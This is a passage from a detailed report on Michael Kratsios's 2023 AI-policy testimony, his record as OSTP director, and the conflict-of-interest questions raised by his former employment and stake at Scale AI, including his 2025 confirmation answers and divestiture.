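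His other advice was to carry out existing law before writing more. He cited a Stanford study of 45 requirements in two of Trump's executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of them, which is to say at most 17. The White House budget office still had not published guidance that the act required on how agencies should use and buy AI. (It released a draft two weeks later.)

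This was a fair criticism, though some of it applied to him. He had been chief technology officer for most of the two years after Trump signed the 2019 order, and the guidance it called for on private-sector AI came out more than a year late. Slow agencies can also be an argument for stricter laws, because a Congress that sees its AI laws ignored may reasonably decide to write them.

Kratsios asked Congress to establish and fund the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, datasets and teaching materials. Training a large model costs far more than a university department can pay, and the resource would let academic researchers do work that otherwise only companies could afford. He called good training data "the bedrock for developing responsible AI systems" and hoped the resource would lead agencies to clean up and release more of their data. He also wanted the government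 to keep funding university research and to work on AI standards through the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

He credited the Biden administration with recognizing the value of testing. He mentioned the voluntary safety commitments it had obtained from AI companies, but did not mention that Scale had signed them that September as part of a second group, of eight companies. The signatories promised to test their systems before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing, and to share what they learned about risks. The government had no way to enforce these promises. Scale tested other developers' models, so it also stood to gain customers from the promise of outside testing.

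Biden signed his executive order on AI 12 days after the hearing. It directed the Energy Department to develop ways of testing models and ordered a pilot of the research resource, two of the ideas in Kratsios's testimony. It also departed from a purely sector-specific approach by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, whatever the models were used for. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

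The day after he testified, Kratsios appeared on Fox Business. According to the headline, he urged the government to act "very carefully" so that China would not steal America's AI strategy. Over the next year he spoke to the BBC and appeared on the podcast *You Might Be Right*. He also went to two conferences in Saudi Arabia, a POLITICO summit (his second in a year), and a generative AI summit in Oxford. The advertised subjects included geopolitics and the role of companies in AI policy.

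### The same views in office

Kratsios still favors sector-specific regulation. In January 2026 he told a House panel that the most important part of the administration's planned framework was "a use-case sector-specific approach," according to MeriTalk's *Trump AI plan faces lawmaker skepticism over state preemption*. He had used almost the same words in 2023.

He has changed his position on new legislation. In 2023 he told Congress to first make sure that agencies carried out existing law. By September 2025 he was testifying that there were limits to what the executive branch could do alone, a point Senator Ted Cruz took up in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). In January 2026 Kratsios said companies needed "regulatory clarity and certainty" from both Congress and the executive branch, though Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*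 (2026) notes that he gave few details.

The likely reason is that several states had passed AI laws by then and the administration wanted a single set of national rules, as Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* explains. His 2023 testimony had not mentioned state laws. At the January hearing, Democrats attacked the administration for trying to block AI rules in the states and abroad, according to Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026). Still, a federal law that mainly overrides state rules is compatible with his old dislike of a broad AI statute, because he wants Congress to act so that there will be less regulation overall.

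His ideas on testing and data have survived in altered form. In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, the host introduced him as one of the key forces behind the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan supports testing and the research resource, but it gives the lead on frontier risks to a center within NIST and has the Energy Department support it. The department gained a larger role in November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission to pool its laboratories' data and computing power for AI research.

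His support for federal research funding is harder to reconcile with the administration's record. At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin said the administration had canceled over $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in health research grants. In January, Representative Haley Stevens raised cuts at several agencies, including NIST, which was supposed to lead on testing. Kratsios replied that AI research was still a priority while the government tried to "right-size" its budget, according to COSSA's *Kratsios Defends Federal AI Standards in House Science Committee Hearing*. He also spoke of funding for "Americans," which made some researchers worry that the administration meant to exclude foreign scientists.

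### Was he arguing for Scale?

Much of what Kratsios asked Congress for in 2023 would have benefited Scale, his employer. He wanted regulation "rooted in high quality testing and evaluation," and Scale sold testing. He wanted the government to prepare more training data, a service Scale provided. He also asked for clearer rules on how agencies buy AI, which would have helped any company trying to sell it to them. The subcommittees could see his interest, because he named Scale as his employer and cited its testing method as a useful contribution.

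But he held most of these views before he joined. The budget office's 2020 guidance, which he quoted in his testimony, already took much the same approach. The 2019 order he had worked on was meant to open up federal data. He had named better use of the Pentagon's testing authority as a priority in 2020, when he had no stake in a testing company. One of his proposals might have reduced Scale's business, since government laboratories that assess frontier models have less need to pay a contractor.

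His record since leaving Scale is better evidence, because he no longer works for a company that sells tests. He told the Senate in 2025 that testing new technologies would help build public trust and speed up their adoption, and a year later he was still arguing for sector-specific rules. Working at Scale probably did affect how much he emphasized testing, though he might have held the same views at a company that sold something else. The 2020 guidance was mostly a warning against overregulation, while in 2023 he put testing at the center of regulation and used Scale's work as an example.

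## Scale AI at the 2025 confirmation

The Senate confirmed Kratsios as OSTP director on March 25, 2025, by 74 votes to 25. The most detailed questions about Scale came in writing after his hearing and concerned how the company treated its contributors. He had promised to cut his financial ties to Scale, which were worth millions of dollars.

### From the transition to the vote

Kratsios was still at Scale in November 2024, when Politico reported that he was working on technology policy for Trump's transition. In December Trump announced that he would make Kratsios OSTP director and assistant to the president for science and technology. The Senate received the nomination the week of the inauguration, according to Braswell.

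Only the directorship needed a Senate vote. Kratsios already had his other White House title when he wrote in the committee's questionnaire that he held Scale shares and options. So for some weeks he apparently had both a White House appointment and a stake in an AI company. That is legal as long as the official stays out of decisions that would affect the company's value.

His supporters also wrote to the Senate. Founders, investors and executives praised his qualifications in *Nomination Endorsement for White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Leadership* (2025). Right-of-center organizations and individuals did the same in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter in Support of Michael Kratsios's Nomination to Lead OSTP* (2025). Kratsios had sat on that foundation's board until the same month.

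The Senate Commerce Committee held a confirmation hearing for Kratsios and Mark Meador, a nominee to the Federal Trade Commission, on February 25. In his opening remarks, *Statement of Michael J.K. Kratsios* (Kratsios, 2025), Kratsios described his work in the first Trump administration and then discussed competition with China, but did not mention Scale.

Much of the discussion was about the administration's cuts. Kratsios told senators it was "common sense" to evaluate agencies for possible cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *Michael Kratsios confirmed to lead OSTP* (2025). When they asked him to honor existing agreements under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories, he deferred to the commerce secretary.

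After the hearing, Democrats sent Kratsios similar written questions, known as questions for the record. Amy Klobuchar asked about reports that the administration planned to fire new AI staff at NIST. Kratsios replied that OSTP had no hiring power over other agencies. Maria Cantwell asked whether cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by two-thirds would help American leadership in technology. He said the administration had not yet proposed a budget and that the foundation had received record funding when he was chief technology officer.

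Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 21 of Kratsios's 74 votes came from Democrats or the independents who caucus with them. Most senators voted for him despite the dispute over Scale's contributors.

### The contributors

Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, began her written questions with Scale. She cited an August 2023 Washington Post report on its operations in the Philippines, where the company had allegedly delayed or canceled payments and often paid less than the minimum wage. She also cited several American lawsuits, one of which alleged that Scale had required workers to view images of murders, fatal car accidents and assaults on children without proper safeguards, and that some had suffered psychological harm. Former workers had also complained to her office, alleging "wage theft and other broken promises on compensation."

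The newspaper report and the court complaints are public, although a complaint gives only one side's account. Cantwell did not publish the whistleblowers' statements with her questions, so readers cannot judge how many workers the statements covered or how typical those workers' experiences were.

She asked Kratsios four things:

1. What had he done to make sure that Scale paid its workers fairly?
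2. How had he protected them from traumatic material?
3. How did sending work to countries with weak labor protections fit with his support for American leadership in AI?
4. Would he push for fair and ethical standards for AI workers if the Senate confirmed him?

Kratsios replied to each of the first three questions that he "did not work on the part of the business" that dealt with contributors. On offshore work, he added that he would encourage responsible supply chains that "uphold American values." On standards, he said he was committed to policies that protect workers and advance innovation, but named none.

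His answer about pay is plausible. A large company can easily have separate executives for government sales and contributors, and no public evidence shows that Kratsios set contributors' pay or chose their tasks. His answer about offshore work is less satisfactory, because Cantwell was asking about Scale's business model and Kratsios neither defended nor criticized its reliance on cheap labor abroad. He had written on his résumé that he "led Scale's business strategy." In the questionnaire, he took some credit for the company's rapid growth and described overseeing "complex operational and strategic decisions." Someone with that job would presumably have known about the offshore labor, even if he had no part in managing it.

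Scale's largest government contract was also for labeled data, and Kratsios oversaw the unit that sold to the government. These facts do not contradict his answer, because the company may have used different workers for military images.

Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked more broadly about Kratsios's plan to improve the "working conditions, wages, and benefits of AI data workers." Kratsios answered that labor policy involves several agencies and that he looked forward to learning about current policies on responsible practices in federal AI programs. He did not commit to recommending labor standards for companies that label data for the government. OSTP cannot set wages, but it coordinates policy and could have recommended such standards.

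### The lawsuit that named him

Kratsios was a defendant in one of these disputes. In the questionnaire, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that workers had filed a proposed class action against "a former employer" on December 10, 2024, alleging violations of California labor law related to their status as independent contractors. He did not name the employer, but it was almost certainly Scale.

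The workers' status matters because employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay, while contractors generally do not. Suppose Scale offers a contributor in California $20 for a task that should take an hour, but reading the instructions and fixing mistakes takes another hour. The contributor has earned $10 an hour. California's minimum wage in 2024 was $16 an hour, so an employee would be entitled to another $12. A contractor would not be, unless the contract provided for it.

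California presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat a worker as a contractor, a company generally has to show that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Scale might struggle to argue that data labeling is outside its usual business, but the law has exemptions and much depends on the facts.

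The workers may have named Kratsios because of his title, so the lawsuit alone does not show that he was responsible for their pay. California allows claims against a company's officers and managing agents for some wage violations, but only if the individual committed or caused the violation. A defendant who had no role in managing contributors therefore has a good defense. This gave Kratsios a legal reason to be careful about what he told Cantwell, but it does not make his answer untrue.

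### His stake in Scale

Kratsios earned $751,000 in salary and bonus from Scale over the period covered by his nominee disclosure, probably 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. His shares and options were worth more than his pay. The table compares that disclosure, as ProPublica reproduces it, with the annual disclosure he signed in June 2026.

| Tie to Scale | As a nominee, 2025 | Annual disclosure, 2026 |
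|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | $751,000 | $21,953 |
| Vested stock options | $1 million–$5 million | None listed |
| Class B shares | $1 million–$5 million | None listed |
| Capital gain on shares | $1 million–$5 million | None listed |
| Retirement plan | $100,000–$250,000 | $100,000–$250,000 |
| Health savings account | $15,000–$50,000 | $15,000–$50,000 |

The capital gain indicates that Kratsios had sold some Scale shares before he filed as a nominee. He apparently kept others, since he also listed a current value for them. Those shares and his options were together worth between $2 million and $10 million. His retirement plan and health account posed no conflict of interest, because they held an index fund and cash, and Scale no longer paid into them.

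A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it vests once the employee has earned it. Kratsios gave up his unvested options when he left but had seven years to use the vested ones, while many startups allow only 90 days. Without a promise to sell, he could have kept a financial stake in Scale's success throughout Trump's term.

### What he promised

Kratsios told the committee that under his written ethics agreement he would sell his Scale equity and options if confirmed and would follow "all recusal obligations." Recusal means staying out of a government decision because of a personal or financial interest.

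Two federal rules are the main safeguards against conflicts of interest. A criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, which covered Kratsios for as long as he owned part of Scale. An ethics regulation covers matters involving a former employer and usually applies for one year after the official leaves the company, whether or not they still own shares.

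An agreement posted by the Office of Government Ethics shows how narrow the regulation is. Another OSTP nominee, whose spouse worked for the satellite company Maxar, promised to stay out of any "particular matter involving specific parties" in which Maxar was a party, unless ethics officials approved. If Kratsios's terms were similar, he would have needed approval to help decide whether the Pentagon should give Scale a contract. He could still have worked on a national AI plan that called for more testing of models, because such a plan affects many companies.

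The rules had also loosened. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Biden's ethics order for appointees, International Business Times UK reports. That order barred appointees from working on specific matters involving a former employer for two years after their appointment, which for Kratsios would have meant until early 2027. The ordinary one-year period ended in January 2026, unless his own agreement set a longer one.

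One of his written answers shows how little the rules cover. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican Questions for the Record* (2025), Dan Sullivan of Alaska asked about priorities for federal AI research. One example Kratsios gave was the science of measurement behind "large language model testing and evaluation." Scale sold that kind of testing, and he had promised to sell his stake only after confirmation. The answer was reasonable, but more federal spending on the subject may well create business for Scale, and recusal does little about such broad effects.

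### When did he sell?

Kratsios no longer held Scale equity by the end of 2025, judging by his 2026 disclosure. He had to list any asset from his former job that was still worth more than $1,000, and he listed no Scale shares or options. An ethics official at OSTP concluded that he was complying with the law, and the Office of Government Ethics certified the disclosure in July 2026.

The timing of any sale matters because Meta's investment in June 2025 valued Scale at over $29 billion, about twice its valuation a year earlier. Nominees usually have 90 days after confirmation to sell, which for Kratsios meant until June 23, shortly after the deal.

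Options can gain a larger percentage than shares from such a jump. Suppose an employee has an option to buy a share for $5 when the share is worth $14. The option is worth $9 if used immediately. If the share rises to $29, the option is worth $24, an increase of 167 percent, compared with 107 percent for the share. Kratsios could therefore have made far more by selling after Meta's investment than before it. Doing so would not have been improper in itself, since shares in a private company are hard to sell and a large investment often gives their owners a chance to sell them.

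Kratsios's filings do not show when he sold his Scale stake. He reported no transactions in his 2026 disclosure, and the transactions ProPublica has collected from his other reports do not include a Scale sale. He also listed no capital gain from Scale for 2025, which is odd if he sold at a profit that year.

An official who has to sell an asset can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which postpones the tax on the gain. At the top federal rate of 20 percent, the postponed tax on a $3 million gain would be $600,000. The official must put the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale, as the Office of Government Ethics (2025) explains in a certificate for another appointee.

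The Office of Government Ethics lists two certificates for Kratsios, numbers 62 and 63 for 2025. The list does not give their dates or the assets they cover, which might be cryptocurrency that he had also promised to sell. Number 76 is dated April 22, so if the office numbers certificates in order, he had permission to sell by then, well before Meta's investment.

Kratsios's purchase of between $1 million and $5 million of an index fund on August 18 suggests a later sale. The certificates allow that investment, and if he was reinvesting money from Scale within the 60 days, he sold no earlier than about June 19, after Meta's investment. But no document connects the fund to Scale, and he might have bought it with cash he had reported as a nominee, without selling anything. The date of the sale remains unknown.

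### "None"

Kratsios wrote "None" where the committee's questionnaire asked about efforts to influence policy, but on the attached résumé he said that at Scale he had overseen "strategic engagements with governments and policymakers." This answer was harder to reconcile with his job than anything he told Cantwell, because it is difficult to see what those engagements were for if none of them was meant to influence policy, even indirectly.

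Kratsios most likely read the question narrowly, as being about paid lobbying. It appeared in the section on conflicts of interest, and he had nothing to gain by hiding his work with policymakers in one answer while advertising it on his résumé. But a complete answer would have mentioned the engagements. Cantwell did not raise the point in her written questions.

### Scale's government work since 2025

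Scale has kept selling to the Pentagon since Kratsios returned to the White House. By July 2026, it had won seven defense contracts worth $12.3 million in Trump's second term, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is small compared with the Army contract from 2020, but Scale's CDAO agreement allows for much more, with a ceiling of $500 million.

No public evidence shows that Kratsios played any part in these awards. OSTP does not award Pentagon contracts.

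The company has dealt with his office more directly on research policy. OSTP asked the public for ideas on speeding up American science, partly to inform the Genesis Mission. Scale AI responded, strongly supporting the aim and describing its experience in developing and evaluating AI systems. Companies routinely answer such requests, and doing so gives them no special access. But Kratsios's office was collecting advice from his former employer on a program he had helped introduce.

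### The revolving door

Critics see his career as an example of the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it regulates or buys from. The Revolving Door Project lists his jobs at Thiel's firms and Scale alongside the policies he has worked on since, such as cutting AI regulation and making it easier to build data centers. It also objects that industry executives and investors hold almost all the seats on the president's science advisory council, which Kratsios co-chairs.

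The group does not identify any decision Kratsios made to benefit Scale. Its stronger argument is that someone who has spent years in an industry may come to see its interests as the country's, and that selling shares does not change this. The argument is weaker in Kratsios's case because he was already promoting light regulation of AI before Scale hired him.

Kratsios told the committee that private companies were responsible for much of the innovation in AI and that his industry background would help him "bridge the gap between government and industry." An official who has worked at a company that tests language models should be better at judging which tests are useful and which mainly produce paperwork. But by his own account his experience did not extend to the contributors, on whom much of Scale's business depended, so he had less to offer on how the industry treats its workers.

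He has since encouraged others to make the same move. The Revolving Door Project credits him with leading Tech Force, a program to recruit about 1,000 technologists from companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Palantir for two-year terms in federal agencies. The program could give agencies skills they badly need. It will also create many more potential conflicts of interest, and most of the recruits will probably be too junior to file public disclosures like his.
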